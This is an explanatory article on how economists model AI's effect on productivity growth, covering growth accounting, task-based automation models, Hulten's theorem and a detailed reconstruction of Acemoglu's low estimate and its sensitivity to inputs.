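# AI and Productivity Growth: Optimistic and Skeptical Economic Models of Task Automation

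## What do economists disagree about, and how is productivity measured?

Productivity is what an economy produces relative to the work and equipment it uses. Over long periods, its growth is the main reason people become richer. Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, economists have made very different estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to that growth, though most use a similar method. They divide the economy's work into tasks, estimate how many of those tasks AI can do or speed up, and multiply by the money this saves.

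Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gives the lowest of the well-known estimates. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he puts the productivity gain from AI at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points (pp) a year. A gain of 1 pp would raise yearly growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, for example. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68 pp a year, about ten times as much as Acemoglu. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated just under 1.5 pp a year in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). Growth is much higher in some models where far more capable AI takes over most or all human work. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Cunningham lists one such model with growth of 18 percent a year and another with 30 percent.

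Part of this spread comes from the yardstick, because the forecasts do not all measure the same thing.

### Growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise through capital deepening, which is an increase in capital (buildings, equipment and software) per hour worked. For example, workers might get faster machines, or their software might run on a bigger data centre. Labour productivity can also rise through growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which means that the same hours and capital produce more than before.

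Growth accounting is the arithmetic that separates the two:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

National income is divided into the labour share, which is paid to workers, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. These shares serve as weights because, in a competitive market, an input earns roughly what it adds to output. If capital earns a third of all income, 1 percent more capital should yield about a third of a percent more output.

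In a hypothetical economy with a capital share of one third and a labour share of two thirds, capital grows by 3 percent in one year, hours worked by 0.6 percent and output by 2.2 percent. Capital contributes 1.0 point of the output growth (a third of 3) and labour contributes 0.4 (two thirds of 0.6). The remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 1.6 percent, which is output growth minus the growth in hours. TFP contributes 0.8 points of this, and capital deepening contributes the other 0.8 (a third of the 2.4 points by which capital outgrew hours).

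Economists cannot observe total factor productivity (TFP) directly. Statisticians measure output and hours worked, and estimate capital, which is harder. TFP is the part of output that hours and capital do not explain, so it includes the effects of better technology and better management, as well as any errors in measuring output, hours or capital.

Suppose AI adds 0.6 pp to TFP growth. If capital keeps growing at the same rate as before, output growth also rises by 0.6 pp. But higher productivity makes investment more attractive, and over time capital tends to grow as fast as output. Let x be the total extra output growth. It equals the 0.6 pp from TFP plus a third of the extra growth in capital, which is now also x. So x = 0.6 + x/3, which gives x = 0.9. Once capital has adjusted, the same AI adds 0.6 pp to TFP growth and 0.9 pp to output growth.

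Published forecasts show this ratio. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has main estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 pp for labour productivity. The difference between the two measures also explains why Acemoglu can seem to have several estimates. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his forecast for gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. That is roughly double his TFP figure because it includes the investment that AI brings.

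Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's are for TFP, while Goldman Sachs's is for labour productivity. Multiplying the TFP estimates by 1.5 converts them to labour productivity, giving about 0.1 pp a year for Acemoglu and 1.0 pp for Aghion and Bunel, compared with 1.5 pp for Goldman Sachs. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two converted figures. Much of the apparent gap between Aghion and Bunel and Goldman Sachs therefore comes from the different measures, but Acemoglu's estimate is still about a tenth of Aghion and Bunel's. Haskel and Corrado cite a wider range of labour productivity estimates, from 0.12 to 3.5 pp a year.

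### How large is a percentage point?

Over ten years, some of these fractions of a percentage point make only a small difference to output. The table starts with an output of 100 and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, then adds each of the three headline figures to that growth rate as if all three were in the same units.

| Extra growth per year | Output after ten years | Gain over the no-AI path | Same gain in years of ordinary growth |
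|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121.9 | – | – |
| 0.07 pp | 122.7 | 0.7% | About 4 months |
| 0.7 pp | 130.5 | 7.1% | About 3½ years |
| 1.5 pp | 141.1 | 15.7% | More than 7 years |

After ten years, the lowest figure would put the economy four months ahead of where it would otherwise be, a gain hardly anyone would notice. The highest would put it more than seven years ahead.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US output per person has grown at a stable rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electrification, the car and the computer all arrived in that period, and none permanently changed the rate. This is a reason for caution about any forecast of a lasting change, although growth might have faded without these technologies. Output per person differs from output per hour because it also depends on how many people work and for how long, but the two have grown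 at similar rates over long periods. MIT puts US productivity growth since 1947 at about 2 percent a year, and GDP growth, which includes population growth, at about 3 percent. Productivity grew more slowly in the decade through 2022, at 1.3 percent a year, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. An extra 1.5 percentage points would more than double that rate.

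Official forecasters expect less dramatic growth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares projections for the US Congress, expects GDP to grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). This is growth in total output, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2 percent figure, which is per person. An ageing population holds growth down. According to the fuller report behind the slides (CBO, 2026), productivity will grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI (which produces text, images and code), but slow growth in the labour supply will limit the growth in output. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts AI's contribution at only 0.1 pp, close to Acemoglu's estimate, and contrasts CBO's 1.8 percent with the 3.0 percent that the US administration expects.

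Policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised their estimate of longer-run growth from 1.8 to 2.0 percent in March 2026, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2026) shows the same estimate in September.

### A higher level or faster growth

The table covers only ten years, and what happens to growth after that matters more than the figures in it. A technology can raise the level of output once, so that the economy grows faster while firms adopt it and then returns to its old growth rate, with output higher than it would otherwise have been. Or it can raise the growth rate itself, in which case the gain keeps compounding.

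Aghion and Bunel state that their 0.68 pp estimate reflects a rise in the level of productivity. They write that the gains from adoption cease once the whole economy has adopted AI in producing goods and services. A permanent effect on growth would need another source, and they suggest AI that helps to produce new ideas, which their estimate leaves out.

A calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek (2023), which Cunningham summarises, shows how much the two effects differ. Suppose generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive on average, and that their work makes up 60 percent of the economy. Output then rises by 18 percent (0.3 × 0.6), which they assume takes ten years. Ordinary productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year would make output about a third larger after twenty years. With the one-off gain from AI, output would be almost 60 percent larger.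 If AI also speeds up innovation and so adds 1 percentage point to growth every year, output nearly doubles.

Spread over its ten years, the 18 percent gain adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, more than the extra point of permanent growth adds in that decade. The extra point, taken alone, produces the larger total gain only from about the seventeenth year, but after fifty years it has made output 63 percent higher than otherwise, compared with 18 percent for the one-off gain. A few years of good productivity figures are therefore compatible with either a one-off gain or permanently faster growth, and even a high ten-year forecast does not by itself imply a permanent change in growth.

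### Tasks, exposure, automation and augmentation

Most of these forecasts start with what people do at work. A task is a unit of work that either labour or capital can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer, for example, reviews contracts, looks up earlier cases, drafts letters, advises clients, negotiates and appears in court. AI may be very good at some of these tasks and useless for others, which is why economists count tasks rather than jobs.

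Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not using it would be profitable. Hatzius and colleagues measured a somewhat narrower version, the share of work that AI could take over. They used O*NET, a US database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations, and judged that generative AI could handle 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and complexity, and assumed that AI could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or by hand. The share was highest in office and administrative support, at 46 percent, followed by legal work at 44 percent. It was 6 percent in construction and averaged about a quarter across US employment. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of how difficult a task AI can handle. When they varied their assumptions about AI's capabilities,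 and let it work together with robots, the average ranged from roughly 15 to 35 percent.

A task exposed to AI can be either automated or augmented. If software reviews a stack of leases and no lawyer reads them, the task has been automated, moving from labour to capital. If the software marks the unusual clauses and a lawyer reads those and decides what to do, the task has been augmented, because the lawyer still does it, only faster or better. Acemoglu calls this second case task complementarity. Whether contract review is automated or augmented depends on how far the firm trusts the software and who is liable for a mistake.

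To classify whole jobs, Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would replace a job if at least half of its weighted tasks were exposed, and would complement it if the share was between 10 and 49 percent. Under that rule, AI would replace 7 percent of US employment, complement 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. Legal work averages 44 percent exposure, close to the cutoff for replacement.

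Suppose the lawyer works 40 hours a week, ten of them on contract review, and AI halves the review time. She now does the same work in 35 hours, so her output per hour rises by 14 percent. If she spends the five free hours on new clients, her total output also rises by 14 percent. If the firm cuts her hours and she finds no other work, output per hour is still higher, but output per person is not. Hatzius and colleagues expect workers to use at least some of the time they save productively, and their forecast of higher GDP depends on this. In either case, the gain in TFP is less than 14 percent, because growth accounting subtracts the contribution of capital, which includes the software and the computers it runs on.

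### Size, timing and acceleration

What economists disagree about is really three things, and a single headline number tends to blur them.

One dispute is over the size of the productivity gains from AI. Acemoglu uses the same formula as Aghion and Bunel, but different estimates of how many exposed tasks firms will find it worthwhile to hand to AI and how much they will save on each. Evidence about tasks, costs and savings could in principle settle the disagreement.

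Forecasts also depend on timing. Goldman Sachs' 1.5 pp estimate applied to the ten years following widespread adoption, not the ten years after 2023, and the report described the date of any boom as hard to predict. In a later Goldman Sachs forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani still expected AI to eventually automate about a quarter of work tasks in advanced economies, but they expected a measurable effect on US GDP only from 2027 and a 0.4 pp boost to growth by 2034. A low estimate for a fixed decade can therefore mean either that the gains are small or that most of them come later.

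Economists also disagree about whether growth itself will speed up. At 2 percent a year, output doubles every 35 years. At 10 percent it doubles in a little over seven, and at 30 percent in less than three. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but expects the tasks that machines still cannot do to delay the large gains. Even Ege Erdil, lead author of the model with 30 percent growth, has said that he does not personally expect the US economy to average that rate over the next ten years. He thinks such growth is further off, and that the model may be wrong.

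## How does a task model turn savings on single tasks into a gain for the whole economy?

Most forecasters multiply the affected tasks by the savings on them. This method is based on a model of the whole economy in which output is a combination of tasks, and firms give each task to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper.

### Labour or capital, whichever is cheaper

Suppose a law firm pays a paralegal $40 an hour, and she needs an hour to review a lease. Software can do the same review for $34, including computing costs, so the firm switches and saves 15 percent. Interviewing a witness also takes her an hour, but no machine could do that for less than $400, so she keeps the task.

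Now rank all the economy's tasks by how productive capital is at them compared with labour. Capital does the tasks at one end and labour does those at the other, with a threshold at the task that costs the same either way. Capital does a task if

capital's productivity at it ÷ labour's productivity at it > rental price of capital ÷ wage

Better AI raises the left-hand side for some tasks, which moves them across the threshold. Lower wages have the opposite effect. If the paralegal earned $30 an hour, the firm would not buy the software.

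Automating a task saves the firm almost nothing if AI costs only slightly less than the worker. If the software cost $39, the paralegal would lose the same hour of work, but the firm would save only 2.5 percent. The number of tasks that AI takes over is therefore a poor guide to how much it raises productivity.

Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) put this choice into a model of long-run growth. In his model, inventions reduce the labour needed for production but increase the capital needed, so firms adopt them only in countries with high productivity, and adoption then widens the gap between those countries and the rest. Acemoglu and Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011) added workers with different skills, whose tasks change as technology and wages change. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) added new tasks for people, which enter at one end of the range of tasks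 while old tasks done by machines drop out at the other.

### How the tasks combine

The model also needs a rule for adding up lease reviews, witness interviews and everything else. The usual choice is a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, yᵢ is the quantity of task i, and Σ denotes a sum over all tasks. The weight ωᵢ is task i's share of total spending before AI arrives, and the weights add up to 1.

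The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task's price falls 10 percent relative to other tasks, firms increase their relative use of it by roughly σ times 10 percent. At σ = 0.5, they use about 5 percent more, which is too little to offset the lower price, so the task's share of spending falls. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the extra use offsets the lower price and spending shares stay constant. Above 1, the cheaper task's share of spending rises.

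When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no nurses cannot treat anyone.

Nobody knows the value of σ precisely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI developer Anthropic, uses 0.5, which it traces to a single estimate, by Anders Humlum, of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The value also depends on what counts as a separate activity. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, note that whole sectors tend to be complements (σ below 1), while firms within a sector tend to be substitutes (σ above 1). For example, one steelmaker's output can replace another's more easily than it can replace electricity.

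Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 even within a task, so in their model a contract that AI reviews and one that a person reviews are poor substitutes. That elasticity seems low for two versions of the same service. If it is too low, their model understates the gains from large savings.

### Four ways AI can raise output

The first two ways are automation, as with the lease review, and augmentation, in which software only helps the paralegal. If she then finishes in 51 minutes instead of 60, the review costs 15 percent less, provided the software is nearly free. Third, AI can improve the capital in tasks that machines already do, for example when a bank replaces its fraud-detection software with a more accurate system. Fourth, it can create new tasks, such as supervising a team of AI agents.

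Automation and augmentation raise total factor productivity equally if they save the same amount. The productivity formula of Korinek and colleagues does not include the split between the two, although the split matters a great deal for wages.

Forecasters do not all count the same channels. Acemoglu builds his main estimate on automation and augmentation. Korinek and colleagues also include new tasks, but they assume that these cost as much as the tasks workers still do, so the new tasks move spending back to labour without making the economy more productive. Their model leaves out further improvement in tasks that capital already did before 2024, which they acknowledge could be an important source of growth.

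### Hulten's theorem

Forecasters get from single tasks to the whole economy by using a result from Hulten (1978), *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. The result assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). Mukoyama (2021), *Hulten's Theorem*, gives a three-page proof for an economy in which labour is the only input.

In a simple example, an economy has 100 hours of labour, all paid the same wage. Workers spend 5 of those hours on tasks that AI can help with, so these tasks make up 5 percent of GDP. If AI lowers the cost of these tasks by 15 percent, the same work takes 4.25 hours, which frees 0.75 hours. If workers spread the free time over all tasks in the old proportions, the economy produces about 0.75 percent more of everything (0.756 percent before rounding).

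But firms will change the old proportions to use more of the tasks that AI has made cheaper. Before AI, the last hour of work was worth the same in every task, since firms would otherwise have moved workers to tasks where an hour was worth more. After AI, an hour in the cheaper tasks is worth at most 18 percent more than an hour elsewhere. With σ = 0.5, only about a third of an hour moves before that difference disappears. The move adds about 0.03 percent to output and brings the total gain to 0.785 percent.

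Reallocation can be ignored for small changes because its benefit is a small difference in value multiplied by a small amount of labour. If the cost saving halves, the direct gain also halves, but the gain from reallocation falls to about a quarter. This is an example of the envelope theorem, the general principle that small rearrangements near the best arrangement make almost no difference.

The same argument works when capital is an input too. At unchanged wages and rental prices, the old GDP now costs 0.75 percent less to produce, so the old spending on labour and capital buys about 0.75 percent more. TFP therefore rises by that amount. Adding up over all the tasks that AI affects gives the formula behind many of the forecasts:

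TFP gain ≈ share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving

The elasticity σ does not appear in it. To a first approximation, the gain does not depend on how well tasks substitute for each other or on where the freed workers go.

Hulten studied industries that sell to one another, and weighted each industry by its sales divided by GDP, known as its Domar weight. These weights can add up to more than 1, because a better way of making steel also makes cars cheaper. A task model counts only the value that each task adds, so its weights add up to 1.

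Forecasters often split the share of affected tasks into several factors. In the middle of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, weighted by wages. Firms use AI in 40 percent of the cases where one of these tasks comes up, and each use lowers the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. Wages are 60 percent of GDP, so the TFP gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or roughly 3 percent. The exact solution of their model is 0.029.

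### From a TFP gain to a GDP gain

Extra capital makes the gain in output larger than the gain in TFP, as in the earlier example, where the multiplier was 1.5. Once capital has grown by the same proportion as output, the multiplier is 1 divided by the labour share, so a labour share of 60 percent gives a multiplier of 1.67.

Hulten reports that TFP growth of 1.42 percent a year explained 34 percent of US output growth from 1948 to 1966. When he included the capital that productivity growth had itself brought about, the contribution rose to 2.67 percent a year, or nearly 64 percent of output growth.

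Automation can raise the ratio of the GDP gain to the TFP gain further, because it replaces workers with capital that someone has to build first. The workers move to other tasks and total output rises, but much of the extra output pays for the extra capital, and growth accounting excludes that capital's contribution from TFP. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 8.3 percent higher by 2030, almost three times the TFP gain. They assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. The rental price is 4.6 percent higher, which implies a capital stock about 14 percent larger. With a capital share of 40 percent, the extra capital adds more than 5 percent to output, which is nearly all the difference between the GDP and TFP gains.

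This step takes time, though, because new data centres need land, power and finance. If capital arrives more slowly than a forecaster assumes, the GDP gain by a given date will be smaller than forecast, even if the TFP forecast is right.

### When the savings are large

For large savings, reallocation no longer drops out, and σ matters. Baqaee and Farhi give an exact formula for an economy in which labour is the only input, workers can move freely and σ is the same everywhere. Let cᵢ be the new cost of task i as a fraction of its old cost. Output is then multiplied by

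[Σ ωᵢ × cᵢ^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, we average the square roots of the costs, square the result and take the inverse. For a 15 percent saving on 5 percent of tasks, the average is 0.95 + 0.05 × √0.85 = 0.9961. Its square is 0.9922 and the inverse of that is 1.0079, so output rises by about 0.79 percent. The shortcut gives 0.75 percent, which is close enough for practical purposes.

Suppose instead that AI saves 90 percent of the cost of half of all tasks. The shortcut gives a gain of 0.5 × 90 = 45 percent. The exact formula gives an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × √0.1 = 0.658, and output rises by 131 percent.

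Part of this gap is arithmetic. When costs fall by 45 percent, the old output takes 55 hours instead of 100, so 100 hours can produce 82 percent more, even with tasks in the old proportions. The rest of the gap comes from using more of the cheaper tasks.

Economists often use logarithms to avoid the arithmetic problem. When a cost falls to a tenth of its old value, its natural logarithm falls by 2.30. The AI tasks start with half of all spending, so we take half of this, 1.15, and e to the power of 1.15 is 3.16, a gain of 216 percent. That is exact if σ is 1 but far too high if σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, the AI tasks' share of spending falls from 50 to 24 percent as they become cheaper, so each further saving on them adds less to the gain, but the logarithmic shortcut keeps their weight at 50 percent.

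The table shows the exact gains for several values of σ. In the last column, workers cannot move from one task to another.

| σ | 15% saving on 5% of tasks | 90% saving on half of tasks | 90% saving on half of tasks, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76% | 82% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.79% | 131% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.82% | 216% | 216% |
| 2 | 0.88% | 450% | 333% |

σ hardly matters in the small example, but in the large one it determines whether output less than doubles or rises more than fivefold. If workers cannot move between tasks, the economy gets ten times as much of half its tasks and no more of the other half. At σ = 0, the extra output is then useless because the other half completely limits total output. Baqaee and Farhi point out that free movement of labour greatly relieves such bottlenecks. In the example with σ = 0.5, workers leave the tasks that AI has made cheap, and the economy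 produces 52 percent more of the tasks where AI has not raised productivity.

They also give a correction to the logarithmic shortcut that works for more general economies. In this simple case, with mobile workers, one adds

½ × ω × (1 − ω) × (σ − 1) × (saving in logarithms)²

where ω is now the combined share of the affected tasks. The correction is negative if σ is below 1 and positive if it is above 1, and it grows with the square of the saving. It lowers the estimate for the large example from 216 to 127 percent, close to the exact 131. In the small example it takes off only about 0.03 percentage points. The small example has inputs of roughly the size that Acemoglu uses, so a critic who wants a much larger number from his model has to dispute the inputs or the other assumptions.

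When tasks are complements, Hulten's theorem also understates the harm from large losses in productivity and overstates the benefit of large improvements. Walmart and US electricity producers each have sales worth about 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem implies that an equal change in their productivity has an equal effect. Yet a large loss of electricity would do far more damage, because other firms cannot easily do without it. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that effects of this kind almost tripled the harm from the oil shocks of the 1970s, from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. With improvements, each further saving on the same task adds less than the one before. Over many decades, the tasks that improve least can also slow economic growth.

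### Markets, new tasks and reorganisation

Besides the size of the savings, critics also question the assumption of efficient markets, in which prices match costs and an hour of work is worth the same everywhere. Hulten's theorem does not generally hold without efficient markets, and using it anyway can overstate or understate the gain for the whole economy.

Suppose a bank pays a clerk $40 an hour, but her next-best job would pay, and produce, only $30. Software that does her work for $36 an hour saves the bank $4. But the economy uses $36 of resources to free an hour worth $30 elsewhere, so it loses $6, and a forecast based on the bank's savings is too high. Market power among AI companies has the opposite effect. If the software costs $6 to run and its seller charges $36, the bank still saves only $4, but the economy's gain also includes the seller's $30 margin, minus what the seller needs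 to recover development costs. The bank's savings then understate the total gain.

The formula also starts from a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out new goods and services that AI makes possible and underestimates the gain if the new tasks are valuable. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important channels. Its main example is research. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields of science came to rely on heavy computing. Acemoglu argues that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. Such work can add to GDP without making anyone better off, so not every new task should count as progress. But this doesn't answer the point about research, because producing useful ideas faster would also raise productivity in many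 existing tasks.

Economists usually estimate cost savings by comparing people doing the same task with and without AI, in firms that otherwise stay as they are. But a law firm that can review leases for a tenth of the old cost might reorganise its work, combining review and drafting in one step or taking on small clients it used to turn away. The eventual gain would then be larger than the sum of the savings on single tasks. Hulten's theorem can still be used in this case because, as Korinek and colleagues note, it holds to a first approximation for any technology with constant returns in an efficient economy. A forecaster who expects reorganisation to double the savings can enter a saving twice as large, though nobody can measure that saving before firms have reorganised.

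In the short run, a task model can instead overstate the gain. Reorganising takes staff time and money, which reduces output until the change is complete. Cheaper work on one task can also create new work on another. If a senior lawyer has to check every lease that the software reviews, a forecaster who counts only the hour the paralegal saves will overstate the gain.

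## How did Daron Acemoglu reach a gain of less than 1 percent in ten years?

Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI will affect tasks worth 4.6 percent of US GDP and lower their cost by 14.4 percent on average. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent.

In Acemoglu's calculation, $20 of every $100 of output comes from tasks that AI could affect, but using AI is profitable for only $4.60 of that. Wages make up about $2.46 of the $4.60, and the rest goes to capital. AI saves 27 percent of the wages, which is 66 cents.

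### Where the inputs came from

The $20 comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a study of exposure by Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, rate the 19,265 tasks in the O*NET database, and compared its ratings with human ones. Acemoglu used a version of the ratings that shows how much of each task AI could do, in steps of 25 percent. That version covers the models of the time and software that developers might later build on them. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, then weighted occupations by their total wages, which gave 20 percent. The ratings don't show when AI will do this work, or whether anyone would find it worth paying for.

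To estimate how many exposed tasks would be profitable to automate, Acemoglu used *Beyond AI Exposure* by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), a study of computer vision, or software that interprets images. They estimated that a vision system would pay for itself within ten years in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming, because he had no such estimate for other kinds of AI. In a footnote, he calls this "not an innocuous step".

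The 27 percent is the average result of two experiments. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that people finished writing tasks about 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that customer service staff worked about 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu excluded from his main estimate a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers finished 55.8 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. But that assignment was unusually well defined, and Copilot had been trained on plenty of similar code.

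Because faster work saves wages but not rent or equipment, Acemoglu multiplied the 27 percent by the labour share in the affected industries, 53.5 percent, to get an overall saving of 14.4 percent. He did not subtract the price of the AI, which makes the saving too high. He also ignored changes in quality, which may make it too low, because the writers' work improved by 18 percent, although the quality of customer service hardly changed.

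### Variants and the effect on GDP

Adding the programming experiment raises the average labour saving to 36 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. If cheaper computing cuts the cost of vision systems by 10 percent a year, AI might pay off in 30 percent of exposed tasks instead of 23 percent, which also gives a gain of about 0.9 percent. Acemoglu considers such a fall in costs fast, because these systems also need programming and data, which do not get cheaper when chips do.

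With a capital share of 43 percent, the multiplier for the investment that AI brings is 1.75, so a TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.16 percent. The lower TFP estimate of 0.53 percent, which allows for tasks that AI finds hard to learn, becomes 0.93 percent. Acemoglu also tried a stronger investment response, like the one to earlier automation, and got 1.4 to 1.56 percent. He treats these figures as upper limits because they depend on firms completing all the investment within ten years and investors financing it without demanding a higher return. The extra investment also comes out of consumption, so people gain less than the increase in GDP.

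### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn. In an easy task, such as issuing a new password to an authorised person, anyone can see whether the result is right, and a simple rule leads to it. In a hard task, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. AI then has to learn from what people do instead of from results, so it has difficulty outperforming them.

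To sort the exposed tasks into easy and hard, Acemoglu's research assistant, Can Yeşildere, labelled verbs and types of activity by hand. Compute, draft, grade and transcribe counted as easy, for example, while advise, diagnose, hire and care counted as hard. A statistical model then used these labels and 500 hand-classified tasks to estimate how likely each of the 4,089 exposed tasks was to be easy. The probability was 0.98 for maintaining equipment service records and 0.098 for interviewing credit card applicants. About 73 percent of exposed work came out as easy.

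Nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed AI would save 7 percent of labour costs on them, half the figure from customer service. Easy tasks worth 3.3 percent of GDP then become 14.4 percent cheaper, hard tasks worth 1.3 percent become 3.7 percent cheaper, and the total gain falls to 0.53 percent. This assumption makes little difference, because the gain would still be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks.

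The distinction predicts fairly well where AI has advanced most. In programming and mathematics, a test or a proof checker shows whether an answer is right. By late 2026, AI agents often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Although this work is easy in Acemoglu's sense, it is among the hardest that people do, and AI can save far more than 27 percent of the time it takes.

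His list of hard verbs has held up less well. It includes "diagnose", but Acemoglu now says current models do radiological diagnosis, coding and software design remarkably well. He writes this in *Will AI Replace Workers?*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published in Chinese translation. The principle may still be right and the labels wrong, since a later biopsy can show whether a doctor or a machine read a scan correctly. Acemoglu also argues that these achievements come from laboratory settings, where the situation is much clearer than in a workplace.

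### Which input matters most

All of Acemoglu's inputs date from 2023 or early 2024, and the experiments used models that are now several generations old. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared his figures with data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. In both, the work that AI reaches accounts for roughly 18 to 20 percent of wages. But AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in the experiments and 9 to 12 times as fast in the usage data. People choose which tasks to give to AI, so the usage data probably overrepresent the tasks where it helps most.

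Adhikari says this difference in speed explains most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and one of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year. But in Acemoglu's formula, speed alone cannot close the gap. Someone who works ten times as fast saves 90 percent of the time, and replacing 27 percent with 90 percent raises the ten-year gain only to 2.2 percent, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. The table shows the results of changing the inputs one at a time and then together.

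| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's main estimate | 0.66% |
| Lower savings on hard tasks | 0.53% |
| Programming experiment included | 0.89% |
| AI pays off in 30% of exposed tasks | About 0.9% |
| AI saves 90% of labour time | 2.2% |
| AI pays off in all exposed tasks | 2.9% |
| AI saves 90% of labour time and pays off in all exposed tasks | 9.6% |

The last three rows use the same shortcut formula as the others. The shortcut is less accurate for large savings like those in the bottom row, where the exact formula with σ = 0.5 gives a gain of about 12 percent.

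Even if AI did all the labour in 4.6 percent of tasks at no cost, the shortcut would give a gain of only 2.5 percent. Better models would therefore change the forecast substantially only if they also made AI worth using for firms in more tasks. That makes the 23 percent the most important input, and it also has the weakest evidence.

There are good reasons to think the figure of 23 percent is too low. A vision system often needs its own data and programming for each job, so a small firm may never recover the cost, whereas the same language model can draft letters, summarise contracts and write code. The figure also came from a study of full automation, but Acemoglu also applied it to tasks that AI only speeds up. An assistant that saves a paralegal on $40 an hour ten minutes a day covers a subscription of $100 a month, even if no software could do her whole job at a profit.

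Acemoglu also gives reasons the gain could be smaller. Small and medium-sized firms do much of the exposed work, and they may adopt AI slowly. Reorganising a business is also expensive, and he cites research in which the gains from digital technology took at least 20 years to arrive. He left both points out of the calculation, which is part of why he regards 0.66 percent as an upper limit. But his evidence on adoption, that less than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI, is from 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

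### Science and better machines

Acemoglu left AI's effect on scientific research out of his estimate. He mentions AI's successes in predicting the shapes of proteins and finding new crystals, but assumed that large-scale advances of this kind were unlikely to matter within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that assumption harder to defend, but they do not refute it, because a proof adds nothing to output until someone finds a use for it, and a new drug or material must first be tested and produced.

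He also left out improvements in work that machines already do, because he argued that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. Data from Eloundou and colleagues partly support him, since their measure of exposure to AI is negatively related to measures of exposure to robots and routine manual work. But the techniques behind chatbots can also improve robots and older software, so leaving out these gains makes his estimate too low by an unknown amount.

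### New tasks that do harm

The 0.66 percent estimate does not include new tasks either. Acemoglu accepts that good new tasks could raise productivity by more than savings on existing tasks would. He counts deepfakes, misleading advertisements, addictive social media and AI-powered cyberattacks among the harmful ones.

To estimate the harm, he used an experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked college students what social media was worth to them. On average, TikTok and Instagram users valued a month's access at $53 if other people stayed on the platform, but would have paid $19 a month to have everyone they knew, including themselves, leave it. These answers are compatible because leaving alone is worse than having everyone leave. If the company charges each user the full $53 for a service that leaves them $19 worse off, every dollar of revenue comes with 36 cents of harm.

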